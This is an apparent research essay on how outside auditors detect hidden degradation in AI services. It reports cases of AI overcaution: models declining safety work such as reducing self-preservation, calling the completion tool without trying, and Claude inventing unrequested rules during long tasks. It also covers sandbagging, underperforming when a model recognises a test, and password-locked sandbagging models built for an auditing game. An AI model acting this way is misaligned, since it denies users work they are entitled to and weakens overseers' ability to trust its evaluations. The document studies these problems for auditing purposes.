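2. For each prompt, the tester collects about ten answers from the service and ten from a copy of the model that they trust, with the same settings.
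3. The tester compares every pair of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. From these counts the tester calculates a distance between the two collections, called the maximum mean discrepancy.
5. The tester runs a randomization test on the distance, shuffling the answers between the two collections.

The distance in the fourth step is

distance = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two

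Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers, but a trusted answer and a service answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the service were running the same model, the mixed pairs would also match at about 12 positions, and the distance would be close to zero. If trusted answers are easy to generate, the tester can skip the shuffling and draw both collections from the trusted copy many times.

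Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, meaning their numerical precision was lowered to make them cheaper to run. Others added a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision, a change few users would notice. It always detected a swap between two different models, except when both were Llama models, when it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

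They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, including all four of Perplexity's. Each test cost less than a dollar. In one published example, three continuations from Perplexity all gave a book the same publisher and year, while those from the original weights varied. Either a lower temperature than requested or different weights would produce this pattern, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

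A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. To investigate a task effect, the tester can run the test separately on ordinary and suspect prompts. If the service differs from the trusted copy only on the suspect prompts, it probably treats some requests differently from others. If it differs on both, the provider may have made a general change, such as quantization, that hurts one type of task more.

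### What these tests miss

Cai and colleagues tested the same method under harder conditions and got worse results. On smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit quantization stayed below 20% and was usually about 5%, no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose test was weak only against 16-bit precision. Before relying on a negative result, a tester should therefore check that the test detects a known change made to a model.

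The method also failed when the provider substituted only some of the answers. For 70-billion-parameter Llama models, power fell to about 5% when one answer in five came from the quantized version. Silent safeguards also affect only part of the traffic, so a tester who mixes a few suspect prompts into a general set could miss a safeguard. The suspect prompts need a separate test, in which most of the answers would be affected.

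False alarms are another concern, because honest providers run the same weights on different software and hardware. When Cai and colleagues set the temperature to zero and sent 100 prompts to various services and to their own copies of two models, the outputs never matched exactly. They also argue that the statistical test can't be fully trusted, citing a large distance for Together AI, a reputable provider. The evidence on that provider is mixed. Its endpoints passed every test that Gao and colleagues ran, and it had disclosed that it used quantization, so a large distance could reflect a real difference. (One of Gao's co-authors, Percy Liang, co-founded the company, which the paper discloses.)

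Other methods have narrower uses. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a model from its writing, but the classifiers couldn't tell a quantized model from the original. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Log probabilities, the model's own scores for each token, are more sensitive to differences than text is. But the tester needs the original weights to calculate the correct values, and Anthropic's API did not return log probabilities when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

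### Closed models have no trusted copy

All of the comparisons above need answers that the tester knows came from the real model. For Llama, the tester can download the weights and generate these answers. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this independently for Claude, because every answer comes from Anthropic or from a cloud company that serves the model on Anthropic's behalf.

Each available substitute misses some restrictions. Gao and colleagues suggest using answers from the same API at an earlier date, which reveals a change but not a restriction in place since launch. Answers from a second platform reveal a difference between platforms but not a restriction that both share. An unrestricted version is better. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Because Fable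 and Mythos share the same weights, any gap that an approved tester found between them would come from the safeguards, but the comparison would miss the limit on AI development skills.

Closed models do allow a direct test for routing. Suppose a tester suspects that a service secretly sends some requests for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The tester can send the suspect prompts to both models by name and compare the answers. If the answers are statistically indistinguishable, but the two models' answers to ordinary prompts are easy to tell apart, secret routing is the most likely explanation. The ordinary prompts show that the test can distinguish the two models. The test works only if the tester guesses the right substitute and matches its settings. It would have missed the silent safeguards of June 2026, because Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers.

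A provider could remove the doubt by using trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can prove which code and weights are running. Cai and colleagues found that one such setup reduced throughput by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. Providers have to choose to offer this, and the proof would have to cover the classifiers and prompts as well as the model.

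### Choosing prompts that reveal a hidden change

A hidden instruction or a small fine-tune may affect only a few kinds of answers, so a test with badly chosen prompts can miss it. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) studied how to find good test prompts. In one experiment, they gave 100 copies of a Mistral model different system prompts. Half of the system prompts included a sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. The task was to identify the copies with that sentence from their answers alone.

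The researchers sent every version the same questions and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far apart each pair of versions was on each question. Using 80 versions whose type they knew, they trained a program to classify the rest. To find the useful questions, they put the distances in a table, with a row for each question and a column for each pair of versions, and extracted the strongest pattern in it. Questions that contribute a lot to this pattern are the ones on which the versions really differ. Nobody needs to know beforehand which questions relate to the hidden change.

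Helm and colleagues also used the method to detect whether a model's fine-tuning data included politics, and whether a company chatbot could read restricted documents. In all three tasks, the questions the method chose worked better than random ones, though not as well as questions the researchers had written for the purpose. For the chatbots, ten chosen questions brought the error rate close to zero, while about 20 questions the method had rated uninformative still left more than 10% of the chatbots misclassified.

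In the simplest case, if a share ρ of the available questions carries no information about the hidden change, the chance that m random questions all miss it is ρ to the power m. With 70% uninformative questions, ten questions all miss it about 3% of the time, and 20 questions less than 0.1%. But Helm and colleagues' bound on the chance of failure has a second term that shrinks only as the number of labelled versions grows, so extra questions can't make up for having too few of them.

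An outside auditor doesn't have a set of Claude copies, half with a steering vector and half without, but could build such a set from an open-weight model and use it to pick questions for Claude. Whether this would work is unknown, because in each experiment all the versions came from the same base model.

Even without such a collection, it is useful to know that answers to questions unrelated to the hidden change still distinguished the altered versions more often than chance. Similarly, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. A change that applies to every request therefore tends to have detectable effects on all subjects. If a service's answers have changed only on the suspect subject, the cause is more likely to be a safeguard that switches on for certain requests than a new system prompt or fine-tune.

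### What open weights add

A tester who downloads a model's weights can run them without the provider's router, classifiers or system prompt. Suppose a hosted open-weight model scores 10 points lower than expected on a type of task. If the raw weights score 9 points lower than expected, nearly all of the effect comes from training. If they score only 1 point lower, the service is almost certainly the cause. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1, so any real effect in its tests must come from the weights.

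The tester's own setup can introduce errors, such as the wrong formatting around the user's message. If a model needs several expensive chips, the tester may also quantize it to save memory, which adds a second change to the comparison. Running some ordinary tasks on both the raw weights and the hosted service helps to check for these problems, since the two should score about the same on those tasks.

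Open weights also help the tester tell whether a gap comes from a lack of ability or is a side effect of training. Some developers publish a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If the base model has the same gap, the later training probably didn't cause it. Base models answer questions poorly, so the tester has to use tasks they can do by continuing a text, such as completing a function, and compare the gaps rather than the scores.

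### Faults that nobody intended

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic, 16% in the worst hour. A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips caused several models to occasionally produce tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. A bug in the compiler for those chips sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and models.

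None of these faults targeted a subject, but they could still have affected some tasks more than others. A stray Thai word can stop a program from running but is only a blemish in an essay. Long answers are also more likely to be affected, as they are by sampling errors. If, for example, one token in 10,000 were corrupted, 2% of 200-token tax answers and 39% of 5,000-token training scripts would contain an error, even with no safeguard involved.

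The routing error could also mislead a tester because follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the first. A tester who asked all the training questions in one conversation and all the tax questions in another might have reached the wrong server in only one of them. The error was far rarer outside Anthropic's API, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. In the worst hour, if every misrouted answer had failed, a model that normally scores 70% would have lost about 11 points on Anthropic's API and almost nothing on the other two. Repeating the test on a second platform during that hour would have exposed the fault. A week earlier, when the error affected 0.8% of requests, the loss would have been under 1 point, too small for most tests to detect.

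Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool because long reasoning made the program seem frozen. A faulty update repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The bug with idle sessions could have looked like a task effect, since it hurt long projects that people left and came back to but not quick questions.

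Anthropic found the effect of the word limit by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt and measuring quality without them. One evaluation showed a 3% drop that weeks of earlier testing had missed. An outsider can't edit Claude Code's hidden system prompt, but can send the same tasks through the API, which none of the three changes affected. A gap between the tool and the API would have shown that the cause was in the tool. If the 3% means 3 points on a 70% success rate, detecting the drop without paired tasks would take about 3,800 answers in each condition.

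Users detected that something had changed. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the tool had shifted from investigating first towards editing straight away, and that it reasoned less. InfoQ judged that these symptoms closely matched the faults Anthropic described, although Anthropic did not confirm every claim. But lower reasoning effort and lost reasoning would both produce these symptoms, so the files alone weren't enough to tell which was responsible.

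### When the model itself may hold back

It is hard to tell whether a model is choosing to hold back or showing a side effect of its training. In Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it could draw various things in ASCII art. It said it could draw a cat, a mango and two friends, but claimed it was unable to draw a bomb, death or one person bullying another, although it can draw in ASCII. About three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects the researchers tried split this way, and none split the other way. They selected the published examples and made no claim about the cause. A model that avoids unpleasant subjects for reasons of its own would produce this pattern, but so would one that had learned in training to associate unpleasant words with saying no.

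A more informative experiment gives the model a reason to hold back and then varies that reason. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and was asked to change, improve or monitor an AI model. In some scenarios, it could protect a model's values or independence by doing the work badly.

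The researchers varied four factors:

- The research motivation was either a safety goal that the models might object to, such as reducing self-preservation, or an ordinary one, such as better mathematics.
- The activity was a particular kind of work, for instance writing training data or summarising experiments.
- The replacement threat was present if the model under study was the assistant itself.
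- The assistant either worked alone or helped a user.

Another language model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the results of the assistant's tool calls. An LLM judge then checked the runs for sabotage and flagged a small share of them. The researchers read some of those and concluded that all were false alarms, mostly cases where the assistant had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

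Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often declined the safety tasks, for example because they considered some self-preservation legitimate or thought that a model shouldn't take part in its own training. The motivation mattered much more than the replacement threat, which made no difference to the overall refusal rates. When they worked alone, both models often called the task-completion tool without attempting the work. A tester who checked only the final output would have scored this as very poor quality, although the transcript showed a refusal.

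A model might behave well only because it recognises a test, so Souly and colleagues tried to make the scenarios realistic and then measured how often the models noticed. They copied the tools and request format of Claude Code and ran ordinary tasks taken from their institute's use of it. Given one real and one simulated session, the models could barely tell which was the test, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at identifying the test in the sabotage scenarios, often because they noticed how sensitive the situation was. The researchers think this may be partly unavoidable, since a high-stakes task looks like a test even in a perfect simulation.

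They also counted how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. With reasoning on, Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning, so its zero is weaker evidence. The simulated user could also rewind the conversation and try again when a model became suspicious. This produces more runs without open suspicion, but it might favor runs in which the model was suspicious without saying so. The researchers expected that effect to be minor, and reported results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average of all attempts so that readers could see how much the choice mattered.

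The study is good evidence that these four models did not sabotage readily in these situations. It is weaker evidence about a model that would sabotage only when confident it would not be noticed, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. The design is the most useful part for an outside auditor. It changes who benefits from the work but keeps the work the same. This separates holding back from lack of ability, because a model that can't do a task will fail no matter who benefits.

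### Calling a difference deliberate

Users often assume a fault is deliberate. Fortune (2026) reported that users of Claude Code felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints in spring 2026, and one accused the company of pretending nothing was wrong. To show that a company made answers worse on purpose, a tester must establish three premises in addition to the task effect.

The tester has to show that a particular decision caused the difference. This is hard when changes overlap, as the three in Claude Code did. Even with full access to its own system, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the idle-session bug alone.

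Whoever made the decision must also have known that it would lower quality on those tasks. But companies misjudge their own changes, as Anthropic did with the 100-word limit.

Finally, lower quality must have been the aim, not a side effect of pursuing another goal. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium reasoning effort made Claude Code slightly less capable, but accepted this to make it faster, and announced the change inside the program. A critic could reasonably call this a deliberate reduction in quality, but it is very different from a measure designed to make certain answers worse.

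A model is holding back deliberately only if it can do better on the same task and its failure depends on what the work is for or who is watching. Even then, training may have taught the model to respond to certain words without having anything like a goal. Varying the words while keeping the consequences the same would help to test this.

A dispute in November 2026 involved several of these causes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) describes complaints about a range of uses, including AI research. The entrepreneur Pietro Schirano said Claude sabotaged AI research at every stage and called it a mistake when confronted, according to Playtech.ro's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service, said Claude had secretly added rules that ignored users'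 preferences about skin colour.

Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anything. Its spokesperson, Edwin Arbus, attributed some of the problems to excessive caution, in which the model keeps following rules it invented during a long task. Realtid's *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera* reports that, according to the company, this also happens in models without the training that limited Fable 5.2's AI research skills.

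The two complaints probably have different causes. Anthropic's disclosed limit on AI research skills explains Schirano's at least as well as sabotage does, because a less capable model also makes mistakes at every stage. That limit doesn't explain Kozloski's, since a dating service isn't frontier AI development. A side effect of training against discrimination is more plausible. A tester could check by asking Claude to build the same matching system with a preference about skin colour and with one about height, and counting how often it adds a rule that nobody requested. Running both versions on an older model would test Anthropic's explanation. Similar rates would support it, but if Fable 5.2 invented rules twice as often, its training might still have contributed.

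The apologies that users obtained from Claude do not establish the cause of a difference. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, pointed out that a chatbot may accept blame and apologise even when its original decision was justified, Playtech.ro reports. A company's denial is better evidence, though it can go out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models", and less than seven weeks later it released Fable 5 with its silent safeguards. Outsiders knew the safeguards were deliberate from the system card, not from testing the answers.

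## What outside auditors cannot establish

Outside auditors can test a suspicion about a particular subject, but they are much worse at finding a measure nobody suspects, and they can't show that no such measure exists. If Anthropic had left Fable 5's silent safeguards out of the system card, an auditor would have had to guess the subject, send enough requests about it, and use an account whose requests the safeguards flagged.

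### Rare triggers

Random testing usually misses a measure that affects few requests. Anthropic estimated that the silent safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The chance that n random requests all miss them is 0.9997 to the power n, so an auditor needs about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Even then, the auditor would have no way to pick out one slightly worse answer among 10,000.

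Comparing average success rates doesn't help. If the safeguards lowered the success rate from 70% to 50% on the requests they affected, the average over all traffic would fall by 0.006 percentage points. Detecting that drop without paired prompts would take about 900 million answers in each condition.

Auditors don't have to choose requests at random. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected about 30% of their requests or more, and nine typical requests from one of them would have had a 96% chance of including an affected one. The real share was probably lower, since companies that train language models tend to be heavy users. Even so, rarity across all traffic hardly matters to an auditor who knows which subject to test.

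An auditor who doesn't know which subject is affected has to search for it. Suppose the auditor screens 200 subjects for a 15-point loss, using a reference model to allow for difficulty and Holm's method to limit false alarms. Even if the auditor already knows precisely how both models score on ordinary tasks, this takes about 410 answers per subject from each model, or roughly 165,000 in all. The 200 subjects also have to include the affected one, defined narrowly enough that most of its prompts trigger the measure.

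### Diluted effects

If the category is too broad, the average effect shrinks. Suppose a measure lowers the success rate from 70% to 55%, but affects only a fifth of the prompts the auditor has classed as code for training language models. The average gap is then 3 points instead of 15. Because the required sample size varies roughly with the inverse square of the gap, the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers, or roughly 3,800 per condition instead of 160.

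The auditor can get by with fewer answers by first running a pilot to look for the affected prompts. In the pilot, the auditor sends 100 pairs ten times each and keeps the 20 pairs with the largest gaps. If the normal success rate is 70% on every task, this raises the share of affected pairs from 20% to about 40%, and the average gap from 3 points to about 6. The auditor then tests those 20 pairs again and counts only the new answers, because some pairs did badly in the pilot by chance. The pilot and retest together take about 4,000 answers, compared with 7,500 for a single test of all the pairs.

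Using a pilot to choose prompts for a retest works only if the service flags the same prompts each time. If it flags a random fifth of attempts, the pilot can't identify prompts that consistently get worse answers. The retest also shows only that some prompts in the category get worse answers, so the auditor still has to work out what those prompts have in common.

### What a null result supports

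An auditor who finds no fallbacks can still put an upper limit on how often they occur, as long as a fallback would be visible. If 1,000 requests produce no fallback, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such requests trigger one. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of requests.

An auditor cannot count how often a silent measure acts, and so can only put an upper bound on the average loss it causes. Suppose 15% of 460 pairs disagree and the disagreements split evenly, so the measured gap is zero. The standard error is 1.8 points, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the average loss is below about 3 points. But the average loss is the share of prompts affected multiplied by the loss on each, so it can be small even when a few prompts lose a lot.

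| Share of prompts affected | Largest loss on those prompts that the result allows |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 points |
| 20% | 15 points |
| 10% | 30 points |
| 4% | Any loss, even if every affected answer fails |

In the earlier example, a 15-point loss on a fifth of the prompts averages out to a 3-point loss overall, which is right at this limit. A company could point to a well-run test of 460 pairs that found no gap while one customer in five was getting noticeably worse code.

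To claim that a service has no meaningful task effect, an auditor should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and collect enough pairs to rule out anything bigger. If the acceptable loss is 2 points and there is no effect, the auditor needs about 2,300 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss. The claim covers only the kinds of prompts, accounts and dates in the test.

### Triggers that miss the auditor

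Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay prompted by the silent safeguards, points out that a company could apply a hidden change to one demographic group, one political party or a single person. If the change applied to one account in 1,000, an auditor would need about 3,000 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of including an affected one. If it applied to one person, random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

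The best evidence that a measure targets particular accounts comes from users who suspect it affects them. The auditor can send the same prompts from the user's account and from a fresh one, in random order over the same hours. This is a paired test with the account as the variable. It needs new answers, because the ones that led the user to complain may have been bad by chance. It also depends on a user becoming suspicious, and a subtle loss of quality may go unnoticed.

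Quality can also depend on the conversation's history. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the sabotage complaints of November 2026 were mostly about long sessions with many instructions and revisions. Anthropic blamed some of them on self-imposed rules, which had appeared in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its internal work. An auditor who starts a new conversation for every prompt, which is normally good practice, would never see these rules.

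An auditor could test whether accumulated rules lower the quality of Claude's work by using Anthropic's temporary remedy, which is to ask Claude to review its own rules and drop the unnecessary ones. The auditor copies a long session partway through, then continues one copy with that request and the other with an unrelated request of the same length. If the work improves more after the request to review the rules, the rules were probably lowering its quality. Each observation requires a whole long session, so the sample will be small.

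Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security reports that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked most often that they might be in a test, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warns models in general may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because its methods for measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic considers it possible that a model would underperform in a test to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

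There is a good argument that outside testing suffers less from this problem than laboratory testing, because an auditor who pays for an ordinary account and sends real work sees what other customers would see in the same situation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, meaning the ability to send prompts and read the outputs, and describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". "Guaranteed" is too strong if the model or the service can tell the auditor apart from other customers. For example, a benchmark question sent 20 times in an hour doesn't look much like ordinary work.

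### The AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well investigators can find deliberately hidden underperformance. Taylor and colleagues describe the test as a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and the blue team had to identify which ones did. The teams first played a trial game with simple models, then a harder one with the five models below.

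| Model | What the red team built | Blue team right at first? | Blue team right after training access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks unless a password was present | No | Yes |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | Yes | No |
| Baobab | Did not sandbag, but overused double negatives | No | No |
| Maple | Did not sandbag, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | No | Yes |
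| Yew | Did not sandbag, but was a small model padded to look large | No | No |

The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each model with a small model it knew was harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was, and it had to give clear evidence for its accusations.

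The blue team classified only one model correctly in the first phase. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded confident answers, so its confidence figures were probably exaggerated, but its ranking of the models was still worse than guessing.

Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, because the red team had trained it to imitate the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion. Its mistakes were the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. Harmless oddities also looked suspicious. An automated reviewer thought Baobab's 49.9% score on science questions might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong. The blue team distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, because it expected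 a model of Yew's apparent size to do better. Yew was the trusted small model, and it looked larger only because it had extra layers that did nothing.

The blue team tried to detect sandbagging by looking for unusually large gains from worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses. This failed because harmless models improved as much as sandbagging ones. Cedar gained less than Yew or the trusted small model. The team also had too many combinations of model, task and prompt to run each one often enough to separate real gains from chance.

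Access to the models' internals helped somewhat. The blue team trained probes on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped. The blue team couldn't tell which signals to trust and largely ignored the probes.

Training helped more. The blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew on a single correct solution to a task. This restored Cedar's full performance, and the team then identified it as sandbagging. The same training would have raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time before trying it there. It also raised the science score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points, so the team kept suspecting it. The team classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues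 conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove by training than to detect, and recommend that developers use such training in the short term. Outside auditors usually can't do either. The AI Security Institute's summary of the exercise, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, notes that the promising methods need deeper access than external evaluators often get. An auditor of Claude has even less access than the blue team had in its first phase, when it held the models' weights and could read and change every system prompt.

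The main caveat is that the red team trained these models to underperform when a password was missing. A model that decided for itself to hold back would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and that reasoning might give it away. In the trial game, the models learned from examples of a model that had been told to underperform. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers from transcripts and accused no harmless model. But a real sandbagger might also resist training in ways these models didn't. Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates reliably.

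The caveat matters less when a company deliberately makes its model underperform. Taylor and colleagues say their setup represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and a company that wanted to hide a restriction could train a model the same way. Anthropic's silent safeguards used different methods, and nothing suggests that Anthropic designed them to imitate a weaker model's mistakes.

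Paired prompts might have done better than the blue team's methods on Oak. Oak underperformed by 13 points when the list of available tools used the usual four-space indentation, but worked normally with two spaces. An auditor who happened to vary the indentation would have needed at most about 230 attempts in each format to detect the gap. Pairs of ordinary prompts would not have exposed Cedar, because they don't contain its password.

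### Terms, costs and a changing service

A provider's terms can prevent an outside audit. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests, keeps some of its tasks private so that companies can't train models on them. Its policy is to test a company's model on these tasks only if the company agrees to retain no data. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 conflicted with that policy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

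The refusal seems to have been temporary. By October 2026, *ARC-AGI-1 Verified*, AnotherWrapper's page comparing models' scores and prices, listed a verified score of 98.5% for Fable 5 on the oldest of the tests. ARC Prize's policy still required zero retention in November, so Anthropic probably made an exception. A well-known nonprofit may be able to negotiate one, but an unknown auditor has less leverage. That auditor can write new tasks, but each becomes less private after its first use, which makes repeated testing more expensive.

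Usage terms are a less certain obstacle. Anthropic's consumer terms extend its ban on building competitors to training any AI model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that this could be read to restrict almost any AI research. An auditor who asks for a training script only to grade it isn't building a competitor. But testing for a safeguard on AI development means sending many requests that look like AI development, and the company can decide whether to treat them as such.

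The cost of testing depends mostly on the type of task. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so 1,000 answers of 5,000 tokens cost about $200 plus a little for the input. Long agentic tasks are much more expensive. Mercor measured 1.37 million tokens per run for Fable 5 on its office-work benchmark. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million, that would be at least $11 a run without a discount for reused text. ARC Prize caps each evaluation at $10,000, which would buy about 900 such runs. Those runs, split between two conditions, could reliably detect a gap of about 9 points, but not one of 5. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, which is reasonable for ranking models but gives no measure of sampling noise.

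The company can also change its safeguards at any time, so a result may be out of date when the auditor publishes it. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Forethought notes that a company could introduce or withdraw a hidden change quickly. If it withdrew one after an audit, attempts to replicate the result would fail. Two independent auditors could protect against this by running the same plan in the same week and confirming each other's results before publishing.

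### What disclosure would cost

Most of these limits exist because the auditor has to infer from the quality of answers what the company could report. A visible notice on every flagged answer would let an auditor count uses of a measure that is otherwise silent. The auditor could then estimate the share of flagged prompts on a subject to within about 3 percentage points by sending 1,000 prompts.

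The argument against notices is that they give attackers feedback on every attempt. Without them, an attacker has to judge the quality of the answers. If the safeguard lowers scores by 15 points, it takes about 160 graded answers to tell whether one version of a prompt got through, so a search that takes 1,000 attempts with notices would take about 160,000 graded answers without them. Withholding notices therefore hinders attackers, but an honest auditor needs just as many graded answers per prompt, as does a safety researcher who wants to know if a classifier has flagged harmless work.

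Even so, the security risk of visible notices seems acceptable. Anthropic uses them for cybersecurity and biology, where evasion would probably do the most harm, and considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's, although they block fewer requests. Companies could also delay the notices by a few days. Attackers searching for a way around the safeguards would then have to wait between rounds, and users and auditors would still find out. But users might rely on weakened answers in the meantime.

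A company could easily name the model behind each answer in the answer's own record, instead of in a separate log event as Claude Code did. This would give an attacker nothing that a visible fallback doesn't already reveal. But it would not have exposed the silent safeguards, because Fable 5 still wrote the answers they affected. To expose those, the log would have to list every change made only under certain conditions, such as an added instruction or a steering vector. The auditor would also have to trust the company to keep the log honestly.

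Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade some answers. It argues that the silent safeguards plausibly contradicted Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its models should behave, under which Claude should make clear when it isn't helping fully. Companies could therefore publish a "system spec" that applies such standards to the whole service, not just the trained model. Employees, who can see what outside auditors can't, would then have a clear reason to report violations. A pledge would also make it easier for a company to refuse a government that wanted hidden changes.

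A pledge that banned only undisclosed interventions would have allowed Anthropic's silent safeguards, which Anthropic had disclosed on page 13 of a long document. Forethought therefore adds that disclosures must be prominent. The pledge would cover only changes made while the model is running. Fable 5.2's weaker AI-development skills come from training, so a company could train a similar limit into a model without disclosing it and not break the pledge. Forethought describes the protection from such pledges as rather weak and expects third-party verification to replace them.

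*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than prompts and outputs. For detecting task effects, the most useful addition would be a switch that turns the safeguards off. An approved auditor could then send each request twice, with and without the safeguards, and would need no reference model because the task and the weights would be the same. The auditor could also check which requests the safeguards had been active on, which would solve the problem of dilution.

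Deeper access requires the company to trust the auditor with a less restricted model, which someone could steal or misuse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists lower risk as an advantage of black-box access. The company also chooses which auditors get deeper access, and an auditor who depends on its permission may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

The company may also give auditors a different model from the one it sells. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the version given to METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, before the release of Fable 5.2 was "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Testing the stronger version makes sense for judging how dangerous a model could be, but the results overstate what customers get. An approved auditor should therefore send the same tasks through an ordinary account after release. If the two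 sets of answers differ, the auditor can ask the company why and check its explanation with the safeguards switched off.
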